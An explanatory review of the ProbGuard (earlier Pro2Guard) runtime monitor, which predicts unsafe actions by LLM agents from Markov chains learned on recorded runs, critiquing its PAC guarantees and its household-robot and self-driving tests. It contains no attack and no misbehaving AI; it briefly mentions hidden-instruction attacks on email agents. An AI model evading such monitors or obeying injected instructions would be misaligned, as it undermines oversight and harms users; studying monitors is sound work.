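# Pro2Guard (later ProbGuard): predicting unsafe behaviour by LLM agents before it happens

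## How the predictor works and what its proof guarantees

ProbGuard is a safety monitor for LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, such as using a tool or moving a robot, step by step. It estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe and intervenes when that probability is too low. Its developers are Haoyu Wang, Christopher M. Poskitt, Jun Sun and Jiali Wei. Their paper appeared in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard and has had its present name since March 2026. It covers tests on a simulated household robot and on simulated self-driving cars.

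An earlier tool from the same group, AgentSpec, lets users write safety rules that respond to what an agent is doing or is about to do. ProbGuard instead turns counts of what the same agent did in earlier runs into probabilities, and uses them to compute how likely the current run is to stay safe.

### From recorded runs to a probability

The user first names the unsafe condition. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot, where the unsafe condition is that a fork is inside the microwave and the microwave is on. Each of these two facts becomes a predicate, a yes-or-no statement about the current state. The abstract state is the list of answers at one moment. Two predicates allow four abstract states, and each further predicate doubles the number. The current version of the paper uses a different example, in which a stove is left on while the robot is out of the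 kitchen for longer than a set time T. The three predicates are that the stove is on, that the robot is in the kitchen, and that the elapsed time is at least T.

A trace, the recorded sequence of states in one run, holds much more than these answers. The software keeps only the answers. A run in which the robot picks up the fork, puts it into the microwave and presses the start button shrinks to "outside, off", then "inside, off", then "inside, on". Some moves between abstract states make no sense in the domain (a broken cup does not become whole again), and the software leaves them out of the count according to rules written for that domain. For the moves that remain, it estimates the chance of going from abstract state i to abstract state j as

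P_ij = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i·α)

Here n_ij is the number of times the traces go from i to j, n_i is the number of times they leave i for any permitted state, and k_i is the number of states that may follow i. ProbGuard sets the constant α to 1, which adds one imaginary observation of every permitted move, a technique called Laplace smoothing.

Smoothing is used because a move absent from a small sample may still be possible. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020), on which ProbGuard's proof rests, points out that a single transition wrongly set to zero can change the probability of reaching a state from 1 to 0. If a state has three permitted successors, including the unsafe state, and the traces left it 20 times without ever entering the unsafe state, smoothing still gives a risk of 1/23 at the next step. Smoothing can also lower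 the estimated risk. If the traces left the same state only three times and entered the unsafe state each time, the estimate falls from 1 to 4/6.

The estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from each abstract state. Since the chain stays fixed during a run, the software can store these values in advance.

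At every decision, the monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state and intervenes if it is below the safety threshold θ, the lowest acceptable probability. In the household tests, the monitor either ended the run (stop mode) or put a warning in the agent's prompt and let it continue (reflect mode). The August 2025 version of the paper used θ for the highest acceptable probability of reaching danger, so a threshold in the current version equals 1 minus the threshold in that one. For example, the August version's strictest household setting, 0.1, corresponds to 0.9 in the current version.

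### An example by hand

The counts in this table are invented. They leave out steps at which nothing relevant changes.

| From | To | Times seen | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork outside | Fork inside | 5 | 6/102 ≈ 0.06 |
| Fork outside | Finished | 95 | 96/102 ≈ 0.94 |
| Fork inside | Microwave on (unsafe) | 6 | 7/23 ≈ 0.30 |
| Fork inside | Fork outside | 10 | 11/23 ≈ 0.48 |
| Fork inside | Finished | 4 | 5/23 ≈ 0.22 |

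Let x be the chance of staying safe when the fork is outside, and y the chance when it is inside. A finished run counts as safe with probability 1, and a run that has reached the unsafe state counts as safe with probability 0. This gives two equations:

x = 96/102 + (6/102)·y

y = 5/23 + (11/23)·x

Each unknown appears in the other's equation because the robot may take the fork out and later put it back. The solution is x ≈ 0.98 and y ≈ 0.69. With θ = 0.9, the monitor does nothing while the fork is outside and intervenes as soon as the fork is inside, before anyone switches on the microwave. With θ = 0.5, it would not intervene at either point.

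In the August 2025 version, Wang and Sun learned a chain of this kind from real traces of the fork task. The risk of eventually reaching the unsafe state was 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork was in the microwave. They allowed a risk of up to 0.05 (θ = 0.95 in the current convention), so the monitor intervened at 0.34, by their count two steps before the violation.

### What the guarantee promises

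A different set of traces would have produced slightly different counts, and so a different estimate of safety. The proof bounds this sampling error with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the probability in the true chain. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learning procedure would produce an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability at least 95 times in 100.

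The guarantee limits the error in the estimate but doesn't ensure that the decision is correct. It allows a state with a true safety of 0.83 to have a computed safety of 0.93, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. For a similar reason, Bazille and colleagues exclude any logic that writes the threshold into the property, since an arbitrarily small error can then turn a true statement into a false one. The August 2025 version of the Pro2Guard paper stated its guarantee in such a logic. The current version states the safety property without a threshold and compares the computed probability with θ afterwards.

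How many observations does the guarantee require? For a single transition, Bazille and colleagues use a known bound on the number of visits:

H = (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (|1/2 − p| − 2ε/3)²]

Here, p is the observed share of visits to a state that lead to a given successor, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of states with more than one possible successor, so the chances of error at separate states add up to at most δ. Each transition out of a state has its own H. The state needs enough visits for the largest of these, H*, which usually belongs to the transition whose share is nearest one half.

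The August 2025 version stopped at this point. Its example has ten states, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so δ′ = 0.001. One state has 400 recorded visits, and its most frequent successor follows in 20% of them. For these values the formula requires about 1,087 visits, so sampling would have to continue. But the guarantee from 1,087 visits covers only the transition probabilities out of that state, while the monitor relies on the probability of a whole future path, which may include the same badly estimated transition many times.

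### The conditioning number

Bazille and colleagues use a chain of three states to show how much such errors can grow. From the first state, the system moves to the second or the third with the same small probability τ each, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the second state with probability one half, however small τ is. Suppose τ is 0.001, but the learned model estimates 0.0005 for the move to the second state and 0.0015 for the move to the third. Each estimate is off by only 0.0005, but the computed probability of reaching the second state falls from one half to one quarter.

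The conditioning number B measures this amplification. For a given set of target states, such as the unsafe ones, the calculation collects all states from which reaching the target is possible but not certain. ℓ is the smallest number of steps that gives the system some chance of leaving this collection from every state in it. Dividing ℓ by the lowest chance of leaving within ℓ steps gives a ratio, and B is the largest such ratio over all target sets. In the invented fork example, both "outside" and "inside" belong to the collection. The system is less likely to leave from "inside", where the run finishes or becomes unsafe at the next step with probability 12/23, so B = 23/12, or about 1.9. B is very large for a system that stays in one state for thousands of steps.

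With B included, the requirement that Bazille and colleagues prove for every state i is

n_i ≥ (1.1·B)² · H*

The factor 1.1 allows for the distortion from smoothing. Because B is at least 1, the state in the August example needs at least 1,316 visits, up from 1,087. The example doesn't give a value for B, but if B were 10, the state would need about 130,000 visits. In the invented fork example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, "fork inside" needs roughly 960 visits, but the table has only 20.

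The current version of the paper includes B. Its appendix applies B twice, first to shrink the permitted error and then to multiply the number of visits, so the stated condition is stricter than the theorem it draws on requires.

### Thirty traces

Wang and Sun say the household tasks require between 530 and 100,000 traces for an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95%, with B ranging from 1.0 to 481. The figure of 100,000 looks too low. At B = 481, the formula requires more than ten million visits to each state, and 100,000 traces would provide that many only if they each passed through every state more than a hundred times on average.

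The bound is much worse for driving. A household task tends to move forward, from picking something up to opening, placing and closing, but a car stays in the same abstract state from one moment to the next with probability above 99.9% and moves to another with probability below 0.00001. B then reaches ten million to a hundred million, and the Pro2Guard paper calls the resulting bound impractical.

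For driving, Wang and Sun therefore gave up smoothing and used the raw shares n_ij/n_i, together with a weaker theorem from the same work by Bazille and colleagues. This theorem covers one property at a time and does not involve B. It needs as many traces as running the system repeatedly and counting failures, which they calculate to be 185 to 1,016. They present it as the bound for the property that ProbGuard checks at runtime, but it fits that property poorly, because it concerns the chance that a system starting in its initial state fails before it returns there. Its proof relies on the model's probability being equal to the observed share of failing runs. This is true for the initial state but generally not in the middle of a run, where the monitor needs its estimate.

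The experiments used 30 traces per scenario, fewer than the lowest of these figures. Rearranging the formula for H gives a rough idea of the resulting error. With 30 independent runs at 95% confidence, the error is about 0.24 for a single probability near one half. It is smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1, but for a computed safety of 0.98 it is still about 0.17. The true value could therefore be as low as 0.81, which a threshold of 0.9 is meant to flag.

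Wang and Sun acknowledge the gap. They reply that the bounds describe what formal certification would require, while the experiments were meant to show that the monitor is useful on a much smaller budget, and that closing the gap would take more sampling and computing. This is reasonable for a tool judged by its results, since a crude estimate can still separate a state with a 4% risk from one with a 34% risk, and the monitor often needs no more than that. But the proof assumes that sampling continues until every state has met its requirement. Sampling for the models in the experiments stopped well short of that, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of them, and the case for using them has to rest on the test results.

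With only 20 visits, smoothing with α fixed at 1 also moves the estimates more than the proof allows. Bazille and colleagues compute a separate α for each state so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the statistical error. For the invented "fork inside" state, with 20 visits and ε = 0.1, their rule gives about 0.04. This value grows with the number of visits and passes 1 at about 450, so fixing α at 1 would do no harm at the sample sizes the theorem requires.

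### Assumptions about the agent and the danger

More traces would reduce sampling error but would not fix a model with the wrong states. Wang and Sun say the guarantee does not cover a badly chosen abstraction.

The most questionable assumption is that the future depends only on the current abstract state. An LLM agent chooses its next action from a prompt that contains its instructions and much of what it has done so far, and the August 2025 version lists memory and prompt history among the causes of the agent's varying behaviour. Suppose one robot has put a fork in the microwave because its user asked for a hot fork, and another because it was clearing the table and mistook the microwave for a cupboard. Both are in the state "inside, off", so the chain assigns them the same risk, which is an average over the mix of cases in the traces. The household tests used a chain learned separately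 for each task. This removes part of the problem but requires traces of every task in advance.

A designer can also include the relevant history in the state. The stove example has a predicate for elapsed time, and the driving tests use a countdown for traffic laws that extend over several moments. But each addition makes the chain larger and spreads the same 30 traces over more states. The designer therefore has to balance capturing the differences that matter against having enough observations of each state.

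The method also depends on someone specifying the danger. The software derives its predicates from the unsafe condition, so the model leaves out anything that condition omits. A monitor built for forks has no predicate for knives, and would report a high probability of safety while the robot heated a knife. The rules about impossible transitions carry a similar risk. Bazille and colleagues assume that the set of possible transitions is known exactly. If a rule wrongly forbids a transition that the agent does make, the software discards the observations of it, and smoothing cannot restore it.

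Finally, the agent must keep behaving as it did when the traces were collected. A new language model, a reworded prompt or a different kitchen can each make the old counts misleading. The monitor's own warnings can too, because the traces come from an agent that received none. An intervention in reflect mode changes the agent's prompt, but the monitor keeps using the old probabilities.

Wang and Sun name online updating as future work and point to adaptive runtime verification, an older approach in which the monitor revises its model while the system runs. A predictor can also work without hand-chosen predicates. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read an unfinished run, forecast its course, and use both the run and the forecast to judge whether to block the next action. The model learned from 75,180 examples from simulated runs, so nobody has to write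 the danger as a formula. However, it returns only a label and a short rationale, with no probability to compare with a threshold and no equivalent of the sample bound. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving learned predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety, could reduce task completion, and cost substantially more to run.

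## Tests on a simulated household robot

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the paper, tests the monitor on a simulated household robot with tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark that contains both hazardous instructions and harmless counterparts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives an example in which the robot fills a mug with water and pours it onto a laptop in the hazardous task and onto a houseplant in the harmless one.

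The agent followed the ReAct design, in which a language model, here OpenAI's small 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, alternates between reasoning in writing and choosing an action. A controller from the benchmark carried out the actions in the simulator. For each task, Wang and colleagues recorded 30 traces and learned a separate Markov chain from them.

The paper doesn't state how many tasks there were. Its percentages suggest totals of 192 runs for most results and 199 for reflect mode, because nearly all of them match whole numbers out of 192, allowing for small rounding differences, and the two reflect mode figures match whole numbers out of 199. The August 2025 version describes five runs of each condition, but neither total is divisible by five, so it is unclear how the runs were spread over tasks.

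GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable next word instead of choosing partly by chance. This fits poorly with the argument for a probabilistic monitor, which is based on the randomness of an LLM agent's decisions. Some variation remains. According to the August version, each recorded run starts with a newly drawn task input and environment. A hosted model can also answer the same prompt slightly differently even at temperature 0. But at this setting the learned probabilities mostly describe differences between starting situations, so the tests provide little evidence about an agent that runs at a higher temperature and may act differently each time in the same kitchen.

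### Safety and completed tasks

The table gives θ in the current convention, where a higher value is stricter. The AgentSpec row appears only in the August 2025 version; the other rows are the same in both versions.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop mode, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop mode, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop mode, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
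| Stop mode, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Reflect mode, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% |

The meaning of "completed" is not entirely clear. In the August version, a run counts as completed if it reaches its goal, even if it becomes unsafe before then. A later version describes the 59.38% as tasks completed safely. This fits the numbers better, because the two figures for the agent without a monitor add up to 100%, which would be a coincidence if some runs counted in both columns. If it is correct, every completion lost when the monitor is used is a task the robot would otherwise have finished safely.

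Stop mode keeps the robot from completing many tasks. At θ = 0.9 it prevents almost all unsafe runs, but in at least 87% of runs the robot neither causes harm nor finishes its task. At every threshold, stop mode loses between 0.9 and 1.3 completed tasks for each unsafe run it prevents.

A monitor that refused tasks at random would also reduce unsafe runs, so the comparison here is between ProbGuard and random refusal at the same completion rate. At θ = 0.5, ProbGuard completes 41.14% of tasks, and 21.35% of runs are unsafe. To match that completion rate, a random monitor would have to refuse about 31% of all runs, which would leave about 28% unsafe, so ProbGuard's predictions are better than chance. The advantage is smaller at θ = 0.3, with 29.17% unsafe against about 33.5% for random refusal. At θ = 0.9, ProbGuard leaves 2.60% unsafe, and random refusal would leave about 7%.

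The heavy losses at strict settings probably come from the first step of each run. Each task has its own chain, so its computed safety at the start is roughly the share of its traces that stayed safe. Only 59% of all runs stayed safe without a monitor, so many tasks must start well below 0.9. At θ = 0.9, stop mode ends runs of these tasks before the robot has done anything. If a third of a task's traces were unsafe, it would also end the two thirds of runs that would have stayed safe. The fork task, with a starting risk of 0.04, would pass this first check.

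Reflect mode has a better trade-off between safety and task completion. It loses fewer than one completed task for every two unsafe runs it prevents, because an agent that receives a warning can still find a safe way to finish. In the August version, the warning contains the current abstract state and explains why the monitor flagged it as risky. The agent doesn't always act on the warning, and 14.07% of runs still became unsafe, compared with 2.60% when the monitor stopped the run at the same threshold. Wang and colleagues concluded in that version that the warnings needed better wording. They report results for reflect mode only at θ = 0.9, so it's unclear whether a more lenient threshold would preserve more tasks without making many more runs unsafe.

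### The headline percentages

The paper's best-known figures are relative to the agent without a monitor. Stop mode at θ = 0.9 reduces unsafe runs by 93.6%, from 40.63% to 2.60%. Reflect mode reduces them by 65.37%, to 14.07%. It also preserves 80.4% of task completion, so the robot completes 47.74% of its tasks, compared with 59.38% without a monitor.

The 65.37% and 80.4% figures come from the same setting, so they can be reported together. The 93.6% figure comes from a monitor that preserves only 17.5% of the original task completion.

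### Comparison with AgentSpec

In the August 2025 table, AgentSpec cut unsafe runs by about half without reducing task completion. It did better on both measures than stop mode at θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.3. The stricter stop settings and reflect mode had fewer unsafe runs than AgentSpec but completed fewer tasks.

In their August summary of these results, Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard's 2.60% rate of unsafe runs with AgentSpec's 19.79%. That comparison leaves out task completion rates, which were 10.42% for ProbGuard and 59.38% for AgentSpec. For someone who wants a robot to do housework, reflect mode is a more relevant comparison with AgentSpec. Its rate of unsafe runs was 5.7 percentage points lower than AgentSpec's, and its completion rate was 11.6 points lower.

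The sample is small enough that the difference in safety between reflect mode and AgentSpec could be due to chance. If the totals were indeed 192 and 199 runs, and the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The difference in completion is harder to explain by chance. With those totals, AgentSpec and stop mode at θ = 0.5 would differ by only three runs on safety, but AgentSpec would have completed 35 more tasks.

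The current version still compares the two systems on tokens and engineering effort, but its results table has no row for AgentSpec, so someone who reads only that version cannot see that AgentSpec kept all of the agent's completed tasks.

AgentSpec had also done much better in its own earlier test on SafeAgentBench than the 19.79% in the August table. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 78.57% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, with breakage the most frequent. With it, the figure was 0% in all ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. AgentSpec's results depend on its rules, which the developers had written by hand for the earlier test from detailed descriptions of the risks. A different set of rules could move the comparison with ProbGuard in either direction.

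### Tokens and engineering effort

ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens than AgentSpec on average. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and users usually pay by the token. Wang and colleagues attribute this reduction to early rejection, meaning that if the monitor detects a dangerous course several steps ahead, the agent doesn't make the model calls for those steps.

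But the August version measured this saving in stop mode, where a run that ends early saves tokens whether or not it would have become unsafe. A 12.05% saving would not reduce the tokens used per completed task at any of the tested thresholds. At θ = 0.3, where stop mode completed the most tasks, each completed task would still take about 7% more tokens than under AgentSpec, and at θ = 0.9 it would take about five times as many.

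The second claimed advantage is that nobody has to write rules. ProbGuard generates its formal safety property from a description of the unsafe state, whereas AgentSpec users have to write each rule's trigger, check and response.

This removes one kind of work, but the owner of a real robot would still have to write the unsafe conditions, which SafeAgentBench supplied for these tests. A developer also has to write code that reads each predicate from the simulator and rules out impossible states and transitions. That code was about 200 lines for the household tests, which is modest for one benchmark.

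Unlike AgentSpec, ProbGuard also needs recorded runs. One AgentSpec rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, and it applies to every task that involves pouring. ProbGuard needs recorded runs of each task separately, and some of these should include the accident. They are easy to collect in a simulator, but in a real kitchen someone would have to let the accident happen, for example by letting the robot pour water onto a laptop.

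A language model can also write AgentSpec's rules, which makes generated rules an alternative to both ProbGuard and handwritten rules. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model 25 of 250 risky household scenarios as examples and asked it for rules. The ten rules it produced had a precision of 95.56% (the share of flagged cases that were truly risky) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of risky cases that were flagged). The recall supports the ProbGuard paper's argument that rules written by a language model may be incomplete.

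### Running time

Computing the probability of staying safe takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. Nearly all of that time is spent on probabilistic model checking, since reading the predicates takes 0.07 milliseconds and input and output take 0.6. ProbGuard avoids this delay during a run by using values stored in advance.

With stored answers, a check takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small models, 13 for models with 8 states, 28 for 16 states and less than 50 for 32. The language model takes much longer to choose an action, so the delay hardly matters for a household robot.

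However, these models are small. Each added predicate can double the number of states, so five predicates allow 32 states and ten allow 1,024. Excluding impossible combinations reduces the number, but the developer has to identify them first. Wang and colleagues describe the lookup as taking constant time, yet the measured time roughly doubles between 8 and 16 states. If it kept growing in proportion, each check would take more than a second with 1,024 states. A better way of storing the answers could probably avoid this, since a table lookup need not slow down as the table grows.

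Storing the answers also conflicts with one of the planned improvements, which is to update the chain while the agent works. The monitor would have to recompute the stored answers after each update, which would take another 430 milliseconds.

### Agents left out of the tests

Most LLM agents work with text and software, but ProbGuard's tests include none of them. The August version excluded coding agents and personal assistants that handle email, calendars and banking. The stated reason was that benchmarks for these agents fix the user's goal, vary the environment little and make every change of state visible, so violations should be easier to predict than in a physical environment.

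That may be true of the benchmarks, but the household agent ran at temperature 0, which also removes randomness, and an easier case would still have been worth testing. AgentDojo, which Wang and colleagues give as an example of an excluded benchmark, was built to study attacks in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. An email assistant in real use is exposed to such attacks because it reads messages from strangers. Transition counts from ordinary runs are little help in predicting what it will do after reading a message written to mislead it.

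AgentSpec reports intercepting more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, in tests on 25 types of risky code with 30 instructions for each. ProbGuard has no comparable evidence for coding agents.

The household results also come from the monitor's own developers, who used only one language model and one agent design. An unrelated tool, also called *ProbGuard*, uses a language model's next-word probabilities to predict whether its answer will become unsafe. It doesn't monitor an agent's actions, so tests of it would not count as a replication of these results.

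## Tests on simulated self-driving cars

Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, uses neural networks and hand-written logic to perceive its surroundings, plan a path, and control steering and braking. It is not an LLM agent. Wang and Sun included it to show that ProbGuard doesn't depend on how a system chooses its actions, since the monitor needs only recorded states and a definition of danger. But Apollo's differences from LLM agents also make the test weak evidence about them. Apollo's goal stays fixed, and most of the variation between drives comes from traffic, weather and road layout, whereas an LLM agent may change its plan because someone reworded an instruction.

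In each of the seven scenarios, Apollo breaks a traffic law or crashes. The scenarios come from *μDrive* (2024), a language for writing rules that steer Apollo's planning. In the August 2025 version, four scenarios concerned traffic lights, two concerned collisions, and one concerned another traffic law. Wang and Sun again recorded 30 runs per scenario, too few for the PAC guarantee to apply.

### Traffic laws with a deadline

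A single state is enough to tell whether a fork is in a running microwave, but many traffic laws concern what happens over several seconds. The same group had earlier written China's traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) gives the red-light rule as an example. The law simply prohibits passing, while the formal version requires a car within two metres of the stop line to slow almost to a halt within three units of time, unless it is turning right. The people who formalised the law chose both numbers because the legal text is too vague for a computer to check.

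ProbGuard cannot use such a formula directly, because its Markov chain makes predictions from the present state alone, and a deadline depends on how long the car has already waited. The current version of the paper solves this with a countdown. For example, one rule requires the car to move within 100 steps of 0.1 seconds (ten seconds) once the light is green and the way is clear. When both conditions become true, a counter starts at 100 and falls by one at each step. If the car moves, the software cancels the countdown. If the counter reaches zero first, the state becomes a violation, and PRISM can compute the chance of reaching it as it would for any other unsafe state.

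If the state recorded only that a countdown was in progress, the chain would assign the same risk to a car with nine seconds left and a car with a tenth of a second left. Recording every value of the counter avoids this but adds about a hundred states for one law.

The August 2025 version had no countdown. At each step, its software recorded whether the car had broken the law in the previous 100 frames. This detected violations after they happened, but could not distinguish a car nine seconds into a ten-second wait from one that had just been given a green light. At the loosest setting, that version missed six of the seven violations, while the current version reports a warning in all seven at every setting.

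The countdown probably explains part of this improvement. If the scenarios are the same, it can't explain all of the improvement, because one of the six missed violations was a collision, which has no deadline.

### Warning times and false alarms

The warning time is the interval between the monitor's first alarm and the violation. The table gives the current figures at θ = 0.3, the loosest setting, where the monitor raises an alarm only if the estimated chance of staying safe falls below 30%. The last column compares them with REDriver, an earlier driving monitor from the same group, at its strictest setting.

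| Scenario | ProbGuard's warning time | REDriver's first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.84 s | At the same time |
| 2 | 13.41 s | Later |
| 3 | 0.34 s | Earlier |
| 4 | 0.01 s | Earlier |
| 5 | 6.22 s | Earlier |
| 6 | 12.57 s | Later |
| 7 | 0.77 s | At the same time |

Four of the seven warnings leave more than six seconds, which is long enough for a car to slow down or change its path. The other three leave less than one second.

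Stricter settings can give much longer warnings, up to 38.66 seconds at θ = 0.7, a figure that also appeared in the abstract of the August 2025 version. But they also caused more false alarms. The monitor flagged no safe drives at θ = 0.3, 75% of them at θ = 0.5, and all of them at θ = 0.7. Since it flagged every drive at θ = 0.7, safe or unsafe, an alarm at that setting gave no information about which drives would go wrong.

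At θ = 0.3, the monitor flagged all seven violations and no safe drives, which is a good result if it holds on a larger sample. Wang and Sun don't give the number of safe drives, but a rate of 75% requires at least four. If there were only four, a monitor that wrongly flags half of all safe drives would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none.

A left-turn scenario helps explain the false alarms. The learned chain gives a collision risk of 47.15% when the way is clear and the car is nearly stationary (below 0.5 km/h), 41.58% when the way is clear and the car is moving faster, and 56.78% when traffic with priority is ahead. At θ = 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 30%, so all three states trigger one and the car has no safe state to start from. For its version of this test, the August version reported a warning time of 23.87 seconds at the equivalent setting, which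 is probably just the time from the start of the drive to the crash. At θ = 0.5, only the state with priority traffic triggers an alarm, and the warning time in the August version fell to 1.76 seconds.

The false alarms at strict settings come partly from the choice of scenarios. If Apollo crashes in nearly half of all drives through a junction, even a perfect model would estimate the risk at above 30% at the start of each drive. On ordinary roads the starting risk would be far lower and a strict threshold might work well, but testing this would require a Markov chain learned from ordinary traffic. In these tests, the only setting without false alarms lets the car continue until its estimated risk exceeds 70%, which few passengers would accept.

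### The monitor's own delay

Each check took 100.79 milliseconds on average, more than twice as long as the slowest lookup in the household tests. That makes little difference to a warning of 13 seconds. Unless the reported times already include this delay, it would cut a warning of 0.34 seconds to about 0.24 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers a little over three metres in that time, but needs more than ten metres to stop, even with hard braking. The warning of 0.01 seconds would come too late, because the car would break the rule before the check finished.

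Wang and Sun suggest reducing the load by checking only once every ten cycles. This would suit the scenarios with long warnings. But if a cycle is the countdown's 0.1-second step, the monitor would check once per second, and the violations in scenarios 3, 4 and 7 could each occur between two checks.

Sun and colleagues report a much shorter delay for REDriver, with an average below 2.5 milliseconds and a maximum below 12 milliseconds. They measured it on older versions of Apollo, so the comparison is approximate, but the change in version alone is unlikely to explain a roughly fortyfold difference.

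### Comparison with REDriver

REDriver uses the path Apollo plans to take over the next few seconds and the predicted movements of other traffic to compute a margin, which is the distance between the planned drive and a violation. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85 km/h, the margin is 5. When several conditions must all hold, REDriver takes the smallest of their margins, and when any one of them is enough, it takes the largest. It raises an alarm when the result falls below a chosen threshold.

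REDriver then calculates which quantity in the plan, such as speed or position, would increase the margin most effectively, and adjusts that quantity at the earliest moment when the margin is too small. In an example from the paper, Apollo's plan would take the car over the stop line as the light turns red. REDriver changes only the position planned for six seconds ahead, moving it back by 7.7 metres.

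The comparison in the table has no clear winner. REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios, ProbGuard in two, and they tied in two. Two of REDriver's wins were in scenarios 3 and 4, where ProbGuard warned too late to be of much use. However, the table compares REDriver at its strictest setting with ProbGuard at its loosest, and Wang and Sun give no false-alarm rate for REDriver. A fair test would adjust both monitors until they flagged the same share of safe drives and then compare their warning times.

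REDriver's own tests suggest that strict settings can make a car less likely to obey the law. Sun and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1.2 at three junctions, with 100 runs for each setting. At a threshold of 0.9, REDriver altered between 4% and 8% of Apollo's planned paths. At 1.0, it altered between 17% and 52%, and at one junction the number of runs that obeyed the law fell from 96 to 35. They attribute this to the many valid paths with a margin of exactly 1, which REDriver repairs unnecessarily when the threshold is 1 or higher.

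### Probabilities and margins

Wang and Sun argue that a probability is easier to interpret than a margin. A 60% chance of staying safe means the same for a red light as for a collision, while a margin may be in metres for one condition and in units of speed for another.

A weakness of margins is that comparing them depends on the units used. Suppose a car is 3 metres from a forbidden zone and 5 km/h below the speed limit. REDriver would treat the distance as more urgent because 3 is smaller than 5. If the software measured speed in metres per second, the speed margin would be about 1.4, and REDriver would treat the speed as more urgent in the same situation.

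The margins are even stranger for conditions without a natural scale. In Sun and colleagues' example, the software represents a yellow light as 0, green as 1 and red as 2. Their formula calculates the margin for "the light is not red" as the difference between the current light's number and red's, so yellow counts as further from red than green does.

Margins have advantages too, because REDriver can compute them without recorded drives and the calculation also indicates what to change in the plan. A planner can't tell from a probability of 47% whether to brake, wait or steer. The probability is easier to interpret than a margin only if it is roughly right.

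Wang and Sun describe ProbGuard's probabilities as well calibrated and cite the left-turn scenario in support. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, a collision follows about 47% of the moments at which it reports a 47% risk. Checking this requires comparing the risks reported on new drives with how often those drives end in a crash. Wang and Sun report no such comparison, so they have not measured calibration.

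The left-turn figures show only that the estimated risk rises when priority traffic appears, as expected. For a moving car, the increase is about 15 percentage points. With 30 drives, the sampling error for a probability near one half can exceed that, so even the order of the three states is uncertain.

A car that is standing still with a clear way ahead also has a higher estimated risk than one that is moving. This may be correct, because a waiting car still has the whole turn ahead of it, while some of the moving cars have already crossed the path of oncoming traffic. But the state descriptions don't distinguish a car that is starting the turn from one that has finished it. The 41.58% would then be an average of the two risks, too low for the first car and much too high for the second.

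### Warnings without intervention

The driving results are counts of warnings, not of avoided collisions or violations. In the August version, Wang and Sun describe the warnings as a foundation for later intervention.

With REDriver, one of the group's earlier driving tools, the number of runs that obeyed the traffic-light law rose from 40 to 99 out of 100 at one junction and from 18 to 96 at another. *μDrive*, which describes another of the group's earlier tools, reports that suitable interventions raised Apollo's performance on complex Chinese traffic rules to 100%.

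A warning may not be enough if the repair that follows it can be overridden. At the third junction in REDriver's tests, traffic was heavy and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command, which takes priority over the planned path. REDriver's repairs had no effect in those cases, and its best setting raised the number of lawful runs only from 45 to 55.

ProbGuard would also need a suitable response for each kind of danger. It could always end the household robot's run, but a car that stops in traffic can cause a collision. In the green-light example, stopping would break the rule the monitor was meant to enforce.
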